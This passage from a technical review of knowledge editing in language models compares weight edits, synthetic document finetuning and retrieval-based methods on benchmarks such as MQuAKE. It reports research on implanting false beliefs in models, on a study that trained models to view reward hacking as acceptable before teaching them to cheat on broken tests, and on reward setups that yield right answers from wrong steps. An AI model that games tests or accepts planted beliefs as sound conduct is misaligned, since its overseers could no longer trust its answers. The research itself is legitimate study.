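Each row of A marks the n-grams in one wording, each row of B holds the change needed for that wording, and each row of U is the resulting change to one n-gram's vector. Λ sets the penalty for changing each vector. The penalty is higher for short or common n-grams because they appear in more unrelated text.

If the edit uses a single wording, with a penalty of 0.1 for changing "of Lionel Messi" and 0.9 for changing "Lionel Messi", the longer phrase receives about 83% of the required change and the shorter one 9%. The remaining 8% is left as error because the penalties favor smaller changes. Other wordings, such as "for Lionel Messi", share only the shorter phrase, so including them shifts more of the change onto it and helps the edit carry over to new sentences.

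Cai and colleagues report that after 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen rewordings. The next best method reached 67.1% on the rewordings. Accuracy on facts about similar subjects was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. This measure doesn't cover other facts about an edited subject, such as Lionel Messi, and a question about his mother would also trigger a lookup of "Lionel Messi".

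The lookup depends on the literal text. A question about the captain of Argentina's team doesn't contain Messi's name, so the model doesn't use the edited vectors when reading it. If the model then writes "The captain was Lionel Messi" in its trace, the name triggers their retrieval. This fits the result on MQuAKE, where EngramEdit with written reasoning was nearly three times as accurate as the strongest competing method. Such scores have usually been so low that EngramEdit could still get many questions wrong. The method works only on models with this kind of memory.

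### Whether long reasoning revives the old fact

An edited model can use the new fact in its written reasoning, but each time it mentions the subject, it may recall the old fact instead. If a model gave the new fact 95% of the time and a trace mentioned Messi's club ten times, only about 60% of traces would never name Paris Saint-Germain, assuming the mentions were independent. Real mentions aren't independent, because a model that has just written "Inter Miami" can read it back, but an edit that is reliable enough for a one-line answer may still fail in a long trace.

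When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency from EtCon's second stage, the share of correct answers on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 51.6%, and the edited model often stated the new fact and then immediately reverted to the old one. When they instead removed the penalty for extra content, the model sometimes gave both facts. Both kinds of answer are inconsistent in AGM's sense, but a test that only searched for the new name would have marked them correct.

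*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight edits worked less well on models trained to reason at length than on general-purpose ones. The edit could produce the correct next token, but the model's reasoning then often led it back to outdated knowledge. The paper suggests that reasoning models may store facts in a more distributed way and rely more on distant parts of their context. Because the paper compares different models, something other than the length of the reasoning may explain the difference.

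An edit can also disrupt a model's reasoning plan. After an edit about Messi's transfer, a model should still find his league by first naming his club and then the club's league, with only the names changed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared reasoning traces before and after editing and scored how similar their plans were, with 1.00 for an unchanged plan. None of the methods it tested, including MEMIT with written reasoning, scored above 0.65.

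The most detailed evidence about reasoning models comes from *CRANE*, which tests them on questions paired with images. After edits by three methods that train new weights, including WISE and ordinary fine-tuning, none of Vision-R1's responses followed its usual format of a marked trace and then a marked answer. With WISE, 68% of responses were repetitive or garbled. Putting the edit in the prompt instead preserved the format in 85.5% of responses.

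The researchers also measured how often the model gave the new answer and based its reasoning on the edit. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the weights, scored as follows on new photographs of the same subject:

| Model | Image compatible with the edit | Image contradicts the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, with no built-in reasoning | 92.4% | 86.9% |
| Vision-R1, trained to reason | 73.4% | 43.2% |

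The Vision-R1 figures are hard to reconcile with its total loss of format, since the measure depends on the content of the trace. The judge, another language model, presumably accepted reasoning that lacked the usual markers. Either way, the reasoning model's score fell much more when the image contradicted the edit. With the edit in the prompt, its score fell even further, from 57.2% to 10.8%, so contradictory evidence can override a context edit too.

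Some of these rejections look reasonable. In one example, the image shows the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and the edit identifies the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. AGM's success postulate requires the model to accept the edit, but credibility-limited revision would let it reject the edit because of the image. The rejections are clearly failures only if the person making the edit has the authority to overrule the image.

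CRANE's own method trains a model once to handle such conflicts, then supplies each new fact from an edit store without changing the weights again. The model's traces accepted the edit in 96.9% of cases where the image contradicted it. On multi-step questions with the same kind of conflict, the traces also used the edited entity 96.9% of the time, but only 40.8% of the final answers were right, so the model often failed to reason from the new fact to the correct conclusion.

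## Training on many documents instead of one sentence

After a weight edit based on one sentence, a model often fails to infer the sentence's consequences. Synthetic document finetuning includes those consequences in the training text. Someone describes a world in which the new statement is true, and a language model generates thousands of documents that could have come from that world. The model being corrected then learns to predict these documents, much as it learned its original facts.

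### From a description to a trained model

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that several later studies follow. The first step is to write several paragraphs describing a world where the statement is true. For Messi's transfer, this description might give the date of the move, his new league, the city his family moved to and the player who replaced him in Paris. Whoever writes it has to decide which consequences hold. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, Earth's year might change length, or something else might keep it the same. The writer's judgment takes the place of the ranking of possible worlds used in the theory of belief revision.

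A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each, writes the documents, and revises them after a round of criticism. Slocum and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used LoRA, which stores the change to the model in small added matrices. Every synthetic document opens with the same short marker, which the model being trained reads but doesn't learn to produce. It learns to write this kind of text mainly after the marker, so it is less likely to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

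Training on many documents could produce ripple effects that training on a single sentence doesn't, because each document can cover a different consequence of the new fact. For Messi's move, one document might be a match report from Major League Soccer, another a column about house prices in Florida, and a third an article on how Paris Saint-Germain rebuilt its attack. Training on them directly raises the probability of the new league and the new home, even if the model doesn't represent those facts similarly to the fact about his club. This training can also weaken a direct memory that Messi lives in France.

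But whoever writes the description then does much of the reasoning instead of the model. If the description places Messi's home in Florida, the model can learn that without inferring it, so a high score on implied facts may partly reflect recall. The model will also learn any errors in the description.

### How deep the new belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define an implanted fact's "belief depth" as the extent to which it behaves like a fact from the model's original training. They measured it in three ways, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, with 24 false facts implanted one at a time.

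The researchers tested whether the model used a fact in distant inferences by giving it tasks that never mentioned the fact. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

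To test whether the model would still state the fact when challenged, the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

To test how the model represented the implanted fact internally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. They then checked whether it classified the implanted fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. In a stricter version, run on a smaller model, they also trained the probe on other implanted facts, so that it could learn any signal that marks a fact as implanted.

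The results for synthetic document finetuning depended heavily on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cut-off | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Could not tell these from true facts |
| Event before the cut-off | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
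| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected them |

The stricter probe's result doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may have been responding to words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

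Training on facts that contradicted basic knowledge also produced inconsistent models. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether this model believes the law depends on the context. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies but few crisp beliefs, and treats measurement as the main difficulty in this research.

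Slocum and colleagues compared the method with a context edit and with AlphaEdit. For the context edit, they had Claude write 20 system prompts asserting each fact and kept the most convincing one. Prompted models used the facts in tasks and estimates, but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits, and the edited models often learned one aspect of a fact without the rest. Adding more rewordings did not consistently help. AlphaEdit was built for short triples, so this was a hard test for it, but many real corrections are just as complicated.

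Giving way under challenge can be the right response. All the claims in this study were false, so a model that held firm was defending an error against good arguments, and some of the models trained on documents tried to persuade their opponent of the error. An operator making a true correction would want this firmness, but it would make a mistaken correction harder for users to notice and dispute.

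The beliefs also survived written reasoning. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs, and the model changed its position within a trace at most 10% of the time. The beliefs held up much better than the weight edits whose effects faded when the model reasoned at length. However, Slocum and colleagues note that current training may not teach models to question their firm beliefs, and that future training might.

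### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out which features matter. Clear statements of the fact and consistency with the world description helped a lot, while realism made little difference. With the total held at 40,000 texts, paraphrases of the description were enough for the model to answer direct questions, but it drew distant inferences much better when the documents came from many different prompts. This supports the idea that ripple effects come from training on the fact in many contexts.

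Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing more. On most measures, the probability the model assigned to a false fact before training explained around 60% of the variation in how well training instilled belief in it.

Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference to belief. Adding a notice that the documents were false weakened belief only in the facts that contradicted basic knowledge, whereas a rational agent would discount testimony labeled as false. In this setting, at least, finetuning on documents is more like repeating a claim to the model than giving it evidence to weigh.

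Developers also have to control how readily a model uses a new fact, because training that helps the model apply the fact can also make it mention the fact where it is irrelevant. A model trained to believe that the drug Relyvrio had passed its trials convincingly might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. The marker and the ordinary web pages made such mentions less common but did not eliminate them. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the opposite problem at the safety organisation Apollo Research, where models recalled the new information when asked but ignored it in tasks. The researchers therefore removed the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too.

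### One model for any fact in a tag

Synthetic document finetuning normally needs a new set of documents and a new training run for each fact or group of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any statement in a special prompt tag as its own knowledge. Each training example put a fact in the tag, followed by a document that took the fact for granted. They trained the model to predict only the document. They included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag so that it would learn when to leave the fact out.

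The next test used facts that Qwen3-8B had never trained on. A response counted as belief if it acted on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt anywhere, including in the reasoning trace. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that never cite the prompt, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000, so the higher rates may include some answers that cite it.

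The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to 0.6 with 4,000. The model also abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs from separate training runs when a user asked "Are you sure?" and then said that authoritative references contradicted them. Results were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. It mostly seemed to be following the tag as an instruction.

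Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop models from citing the tag, rewarding responses that used the fact without ever naming its source. The measured belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched the rate from separate training runs. But the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the measure is weaker evidence of belief.

Training can make an answer that omits its source weaker evidence that the model believes the fact. Suppose a model that believes the fact omits the source 90% of the time, while a model that only acts as if it believes the fact does so 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an answer with no source multiplies the odds of belief by nine. If training raises those rates to 95% and 85%, the same answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, because models that don't believe the fact have also learned to omit the source. The researchers tested the model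 on different kinds of questions from those used in training, which helps, but a habit of not citing the prompt could carry over to those too.

They therefore looked for evidence inside the model, using a Jacobian lens, which translates internal states into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" became prominent. In the trained models, a false fact in the tag produced no more of these words than a true one. The reward didn't target this signal, so this result is better evidence than the absence of a citation. Still, the trained models also showed less of the signal for false statements outside the tag, so some of the change may be a general loss of scepticism.

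### Stories and questions that need the new fact

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* uses less text per fact and trains the model to reason with the new fact. A language model writes a short story explaining how the update came about and how it relates to facts the model being edited has already learned. The model being edited then writes questions that require combining the new fact with an old one. If McDonald's has a new chief executive called Robert Sterling, one question asks for the slogan of the company he leads.

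A copy of the original model, the teacher, answers each question with the story in its context. A second copy, the student, usually sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities:

minimise KL( P(response | story, question, θ) ‖ P(response | question, θ′) )

KL measures how far the student's probabilities, under its new weights θ′, are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match exactly. Minimizing KL trains the student to behave without the story as the teacher behaves with it, which turns a context edit into a weight edit.

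These are the results for Qwen3-32B on multi-hop questions. The realistic updates concern officials, executives and company headquarters, and the new office-holders are fictional people. The false edits come from MQuAKE.

| Method | Realistic, direct answer | Realistic, written reasoning | False, direct answer | False, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0% | 0.9% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
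| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 3.6% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Story, with questions about the fact itself | 88.7% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Story, with questions that need the fact | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| The same, also training on the teacher's traces | – | 89.8% | – | 83.0% |

For realistic updates, training on simple questions about the fact produced most of the improvement over ROME and did nearly as well as training on multi-step questions. Multi-step training helped more when an answer combined two or three new facts. With written reasoning, accuracy on such answers was 99.0% after multi-step training, compared with 84.4% after training on simple questions.

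Models were less likely to keep false edits when they reasoned. When a model trained only on final answers wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 43.6%, because the steps exposed the conflict with what it already knew. In one trace, it recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called this fictional and went back to its old belief. Training on the teacher's traces largely prevented this. For realistic updates, training on the traces slightly lowered accuracy, apparently because the student copied irrelevant steps.

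Replacing the stories with bare statements made every version worse. The teacher's traces help explain why. Given only a statement, the teacher sometimes wrote that it had to go along with the user's claim even though the claim conflicted with real-world knowledge, and the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

### How document training fares against the postulates

Synthetic document finetuning is good at making a model believe plausible statements (success), but less reliable for absurd ones. It also does much better than single-sentence edits on implied facts, which are the closest practical test of closure. It is less effective at removing old beliefs and leaving unrelated ones unchanged than at either of these.

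Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that an old association survived in a model that passed tests of how deeply it held a new belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Reward hacking means exploiting a faulty test to score well without doing the task. The trained model defended this view when challenged and applied it in related contexts. The researchers then taught the model to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding problems with broken tests.

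Models that learn to cheat in this way often start to misbehave in other settings too, as if cheating were part of a bad character. The document-trained models misbehaved more than models that learned to cheat without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If they had really come to see cheating as acceptable, they should have misbehaved less. A sentence in the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misbehaviour from spreading to other settings.

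In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did shape what the model later learned. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents create new associations more predictably than they override old ones. They studied a judgement about conduct, so their conclusion may not apply to a fact such as which club a footballer plays for. But most corrections have to override an old belief, and a model can answer every question about the new belief correctly while the old one still affects how it learns.

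The clearest unintended damage is to the model's judgments about what is real. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI system's hidden habits, then asked it whether various unrelated things were real or fictional. The probability it assigned to being real rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*. These changes violate Parikh's relevance condition, since nothing in the documents bears on whether either exists.

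Nutter and colleagues attribute the damage to the order of training. Developers normally train a model on documents first and turn it into an assistant afterwards, whereas synthetic document finetuning usually comes last and disturbs what the assistant training taught. Their remedy, grafting, trains on the documents using the version of the model from before assistant training, and then adds the resulting weight change Δ to the finished assistant:

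θ_new = θ_assistant + Δ

They tested this with five false claims. Besides belief and general ability, they measured how well the model separated real things from invented ones and how firm its preferences were. Firmness is the average of |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that the model prefers one item to another. A preference of 90% to 10% scores 0.8, and a coin flip scores 0. All figures here are out of 100:

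| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Separation of real from invented | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents after assistant training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The grafted model believed the claims a little less, which might have explained why it was less damaged. But stopping the usual training at about the same level of belief didn't avoid the damage, as the third row shows. In a separate test, the marker Slocum and colleagues used also reduced the confusion about what is real, but it weakened the trained behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger found that their model, which reads facts from a tag, kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

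The training can leave traces even when the model's answers look normal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal states before and after training, as they processed the first few words of unrelated web text. The differences revealed the subject of the training, such as baking. Mixing other documents into the training data mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model learned the intended fact less well.

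Cost limits how many facts anyone would correct this way. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per fact to generate documents with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, not counting the cost of training. At those prices, documents for the 2,000 edits in AlphaEdit's own tests would cost $32,000 to $160,000. The total would be lower for plausible facts, which need fewer than the usual 40,000 documents.

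A fact is simple to retract if it has its own LoRA matrices and nobody has trained the model further. Removing the matrices restores the earlier model and all its answers, as DP2 requires. If one training run covered several facts, the same matrices encode all of them, so an operator who wants to retract only one has to train again.

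## Supplying the corrected fact while the model reasons

Document training needs another run for every new batch of facts. An edit store avoids this by keeping corrections outside the model, and a retrieval program looks up the relevant ones while the model works on a question. On RippleEdits, models that read a new fact in their prompt did better overall than models with edited weights. But a store may hold thousands of facts, most of them irrelevant to any one question, so the method also has to choose which to show and when.

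### How MeLLo answers a question

Zhong and colleagues introduced MeLLo together with MQuAKE in 2023. MeLLo turns each edit into a sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami". A retriever (a separate, smaller model) then represents each sentence as a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The language model needs no training, only a prompt with four worked examples of the procedure.

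Suppose the question is "Which league does Lionel Messi's club play in?" and the model still believes that he plays in Paris:

1. The model writes a first sub-question: "Which club does Lionel Messi play for?"
2. It drafts an answer from its own knowledge: Paris Saint-Germain.
3. The retriever returns the stored sentence closest to the sub-question: "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami."
4. The model judges whether that sentence contradicts the draft. It does, so the model replaces the draft with Inter Miami.
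5. The model writes a second sub-question, "Which league does Inter Miami play in?", and drafts Major League Soccer. The retriever returns the same sentence, which doesn't contradict the draft, so the model keeps it.
6. The model gives Major League Soccer as its final answer.

By step 5, where weight edits often fail, the new club is already in the text, so the model can recall its league as it would any other club's.

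The retriever returns its closest match even when nothing in the store is relevant. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, it returns a sentence about David Cameron's marriage for a sub-question about Ivanka Trump's husband, and the model has to determine that this sentence doesn't contradict its draft answer, Jared Kushner.

Suppose the question is "Which league does the captain of Argentina's 2022 World Cup team play in?", and the model's first sub-question is "Which club does the captain of Argentina's 2022 World Cup team play for?" The sub-question doesn't name Messi, so if the store also contains a sentence about Argentina's coach, the retriever may return that sentence instead of the edit. That sentence doesn't contradict the draft answer, so the model keeps Paris Saint-Germain and answers Ligue 1. If the first sub-question had been who the captain was, the model would have written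 Messi's name, and the next search would probably have found the edit.

MeLLo's accuracy depends heavily on the model and on how many edits the store holds. These are the shares of MQuAKE questions it answered correctly:

| Model | False edits for 1 question | For 100 questions | For 3,000 questions | Real updates for 1 question | For 1,868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 38.9% | 20.3% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
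| Vicuna 7B | 38.7% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 84.4% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.1% | 35.3% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

When the store held the edits for one question, GPT-J did almost as well as it had with written reasoning before any edits (39.5%). This was much better than weight edits achieved at the time.

Worse retrieval explains part of the decline. With GPT-3.5, the retriever found every edit a question needed in 88.1% of cases when the store held one question's edits, and in 59.7% when it held the edits for all 3,000. With the full store, 30.9% of the answers were right. The model therefore failed on at least 48% of the questions for which the retriever found every edit, a minimum that assumes all the right answers were to those questions.

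### Rewriting a finished trace

MeLLo corrects each step before the model writes the next. EditCoT, the method in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, uses an editor to rewrite the trace once it is complete. The model answers the question before it writes any steps, so the original trace is a reconstruction. EditCoT searches the store using each step, and the model classifies the results as contradicting the trace, supporting it or unrelated to it. The editor resolves one contradiction per round until none remain or it reaches a limit.

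EditCoT searches the old facts if the store records them beside the new ones. The step "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" then matches its entry almost word for word, which makes retrieval easier. But whoever adds the edit has to know the model's original answer, and a trace that goes straight to "Messi plays in Ligue 1" doesn't include the step naming his club.

Training the editor takes little data. The researchers had the model answer multi-hop questions from HotpotQA using Wikipedia paragraphs. They then cut each reasoning trace off before a given step and had the model continue without the paragraphs. If the next step and the final answer both conflicted with the original, the two traces became a training example. The editor learned to turn the trace written without Wikipedia into the one written with it, using a new fact taken from the step where they diverged. From 14,810 questions,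 this gave 459 examples for Llama 3 8B. Because the editor learns how to revise a trace, it needs no retraining when new facts arrive.

### Controlling the steps

*DeepEdit* (2024) applies edits during decoding, the process that selects the model's output. It constrains decoding so that multi-step reasoning uses the new facts and stays coherent. Because it does not change the weights, it can run on models whose weights are private. The paper also introduced MQuAKE-2002, a version of the test that leaves out questions whose answers conflict with edits for other questions.

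*RIPPLECOT* (2024) changes only the worked examples in the prompt. Each example has a new fact, a question that depends on it, a "thought" that breaks the question into relations, and an answer. For Messi, an example might start with another player's transfer and derive that player's new league. The model then has to do the same for Messi.

A method that splits questions can also put the parts in the wrong order. CHECK, introduced in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (Simon and Ewetz, 2025), looks for such errors in the way a compiler checks, before a program runs, that each function receives the type of data it expects. It labels the input and output of each relation as a person, a place or a thing, and counts the neighboring relations whose types don't match.

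Take the question "In which city is the headquarters of the league that Messi's club plays in?" It needs three relations:

- Club takes a person and gives a thing.
- League takes a thing and gives a thing.
- Headquarters takes a thing and gives a place.

If the model extracts the relations in the order league, club, headquarters, there is one mismatch, because "league" returns a thing and "club" applies to a person. CHECK tries the other orders and finds that club, league, headquarters has no mismatches. If several orders work, it picks the one that moves the fewest relations. If none works, it prompts the model for a new chain, increasing the randomness of the output with each attempt.

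CHECK also uses similarity, rather than the model's judgment, to handle contradictions. If a stored edit is similar enough to the current entity and relation, the edit's object becomes the next entity. With Vicuna 7B, CHECK answered 47.6% of the 3,000 MQuAKE questions and 63.7% of MQuAKE-2002, compared with 9.9% and 9.8% for MeLLo. However, its three types are too coarse to rule out some wrong orderings. CHECK would accept either "the league's sponsor" or "the sponsor's league", because both lead from a thing to a thing.

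### Training a model to reason from supplied facts

Some later methods train the model once to reason from new facts, then supply the facts in the context. The training changes the weights, but they don't have to change again for each fact.

*Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) introduced Reason-KE, which trains a model to reason about relevant edits mixed with distractors, or edits unrelated to the question. In a single trace, the model acknowledges the new information, decides whether it is relevant, applies or ignores it, and then reasons to an answer. Without distractors, Reason-KE was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a version trained without the reasoning. With four distractors, the scores were 87.5% and 78.4%. The trace therefore seems to help mostly by separating relevant edits from irrelevant ones.

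Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, added reinforcement learning. The model starts by imitating 718 traces written by GPT-4o-mini, which split the question into sub-questions and answer each in turn. It then practices on new questions and receives a reward:

R = α × (process score) + (1 − α) × (outcome score)

The outcome score compares the final answer with the right one. The process score measures whether the model wrote the right number of sub-questions, how closely they match reference sub-questions in meaning, and how many it answered correctly. The constant α sets the balance between the two scores, and a trace in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content.

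Wu and colleagues compared several methods on MQuAKE. The figures here average their results for questions with two, three and four steps:

| Method | No distractors | Two distractors | Four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 8.8% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| MeLLo | 43.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| EditCoT | 62.6% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Reason-KE | 93.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Reason-KE++ | 98.4% | 94.6% | 93.4% |

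MeLLo ran on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the Qwen2.5 7B used for the other methods, but still answered only 9.3% of the four-step questions without distractors. Reason-KE++ averaged 95.5% over all the settings. Picking out the right facts from a handful of distractors is much easier than finding them in a store of several thousand edits, so the 95.5% measures how well the model reasons once it has the right facts.

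*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines training with retrieval in a method called CoT2Edit. A larger model writes reasoning chains that lead from an edit to an answer, and the researchers discard those with wrong answers. They train a smaller model to imitate about 2,000 of the remaining chains, then use reinforcement learning to train it on about 10,000 further examples. Some of the edits are passages of ordinary text, so the model also learns to find the new fact in text such as a news article. When a user asks a question, a retriever supplies the closest stored edit.

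CoT2Edit scored between 92.0% and 92.7% on multi-hop MQuAKE questions with three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and EditCoT scored between 78.7% and 83.8%. This test was probably more lenient than the others, because ROME scored 60.4% on it with Llama 3 8B, while Mao and colleagues measured only 21.0% for ROME on the same model. Fu and colleagues define the measure as accuracy given all of a question's supporting facts, which would exclude most retrieval failures.

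The training also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from ZsRE. The trained Llama 3 8B answered 73.1% of them correctly, while the same system without the training scored 100%. The training may have caused collateral changes, either by damaging what the model knew or by making it apply whatever the retriever returned too readily.

### Edits that the model skips or rejects

A model can miss an edit even when the store contains it and the retriever works well. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace many such failures to sub-questions that are broader or narrower than the stored fact.

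In one example, the store contains an edit about who the president of the United States is, and the question is where the First Lady was born. If the model generates "Who is the First Lady?" as a single sub-question, it can answer from memory without using the edit. In another example, an edit places Los Angeles in Asia, and the model generates a sub-question about which state the city is in. That sub-question is narrower than the edit, so the model doesn't use the edit and gets the continent wrong.

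The same can happen with Messi. Suppose the model generates the question "Which league does Messi play in?" as a single step and drafts the answer "Ligue 1". The retriever may well return the sentence about Inter Miami, but the model can detect the contradiction only if it also recalls that Inter Miami plays in a different league. It then has to do this reasoning within the contradiction check, without writing it down.

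Liu and colleagues' method, IRAKE, searches the store of edits before splitting the question. It retrieves three candidate edits, and the model picks one that might help. IRAKE then shows the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Which club does Messi play for?", as a guide to the next sub-question. It leaves out the new answer at this stage because an implausible answer can disrupt the model's reasoning. With all of MQuAKE-2002's edits in the store, IRAKE on Llama 3 8B answered 55.2% of the questions, compared with 42.1% without this guidance.

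Retrieving more candidates helps only up to a point. Going from three to five slightly lowered overall accuracy. The search found 67.5% of the required edits, up from 58.2%, but the model's accuracy in judging which candidate to use, if any, fell from 83.3% to 75.9%.

*CRANE* reports a related weakness in methods such as GRACE, which key their external memory by the input. These methods succeed on the original question but fail on rewordings and multi-hop questions.

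Models also reject edits that they have found. Liu and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Angri, an Italian town, the capital of the United Kingdom. A model may respond by asking whether Angri is really the right capital, which takes it off the path to an answer. They counted such expressions of doubt in three models:

| Model | Required edits selected | Expressions of doubt | Right answers |
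|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.8% | 279 | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 59.6% | 312 | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.6% | 335 | 46.8% |

The models that were better at finding the edits were worse at answering the questions. Doubt about the edits is a plausible cause, but three models are too few to establish it. If doubt was the cause, tests built on absurd edits underrate these methods for true corrections, which a model is less likely to reject.

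### Right answers from wrong steps

A model can reach the right answer through steps that don't support it, so Liu and colleagues checked both the final answer and whether the reasoning followed the intended chain of facts. These results for Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE-2002 include PokeMQA, a successor to MeLLo that uses a separately trained classifier to decide whether a stored edit applies.

| Method | Right answer, one question's edits | Right chain, one question's edits | Right answer, all edits | Right chain, all edits |
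|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 36.6% | 11.3% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepEdit | 40.2% | 12.4% | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| PokeMQA | 48.2% | 33.6% | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| IRAKE | 65.3% | 46.3% | 55.2% | 44.8% |

When the store held only one question's edits, about 70% of the correct answers from MeLLo and DeepEdit came from a reasoning chain that didn't match the intended one. Some of those chains may have been valid alternatives, since the test accepts only one.

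Wu and colleagues showed that training can encourage such shortcuts. They trained versions of their model with more and more of the reward in place:

| Training | Right final answer | Right number of steps | Right intermediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 81.9% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Reward for the final answer | 94.7% | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| The same, with a format check | 95.6% | 39.8% | 29.7% |
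| Full reward | 95.5% | 94.9% | 87.2% |

Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points but left the reasoning steps about as bad as before. Poor formatting doesn't explain the bad steps, because they were still mostly wrong after the format check made nearly all traces follow the required format. The last three models could not be told apart by their final answers alone. CoT2Edit may have the same problem, because its reward covers only the final answer and the format, including whether the response contains words such as "step". Fu and colleagues don't report how often its intermediate steps are correct.

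In 1,852 of MQuAKE's 3,000 questions, the final answer is also the object of one of the supplied edits, so a model can copy the answer instead of reasoning to it. For example, a model given "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami" can answer a question about the club of Argentina's captain by copying the only club mentioned. Distractors make copying less reliable. On these questions, adding two distractors cut EditCoT's accuracy from 64.3% to 25.5%, while Reason-KE++'s fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%.

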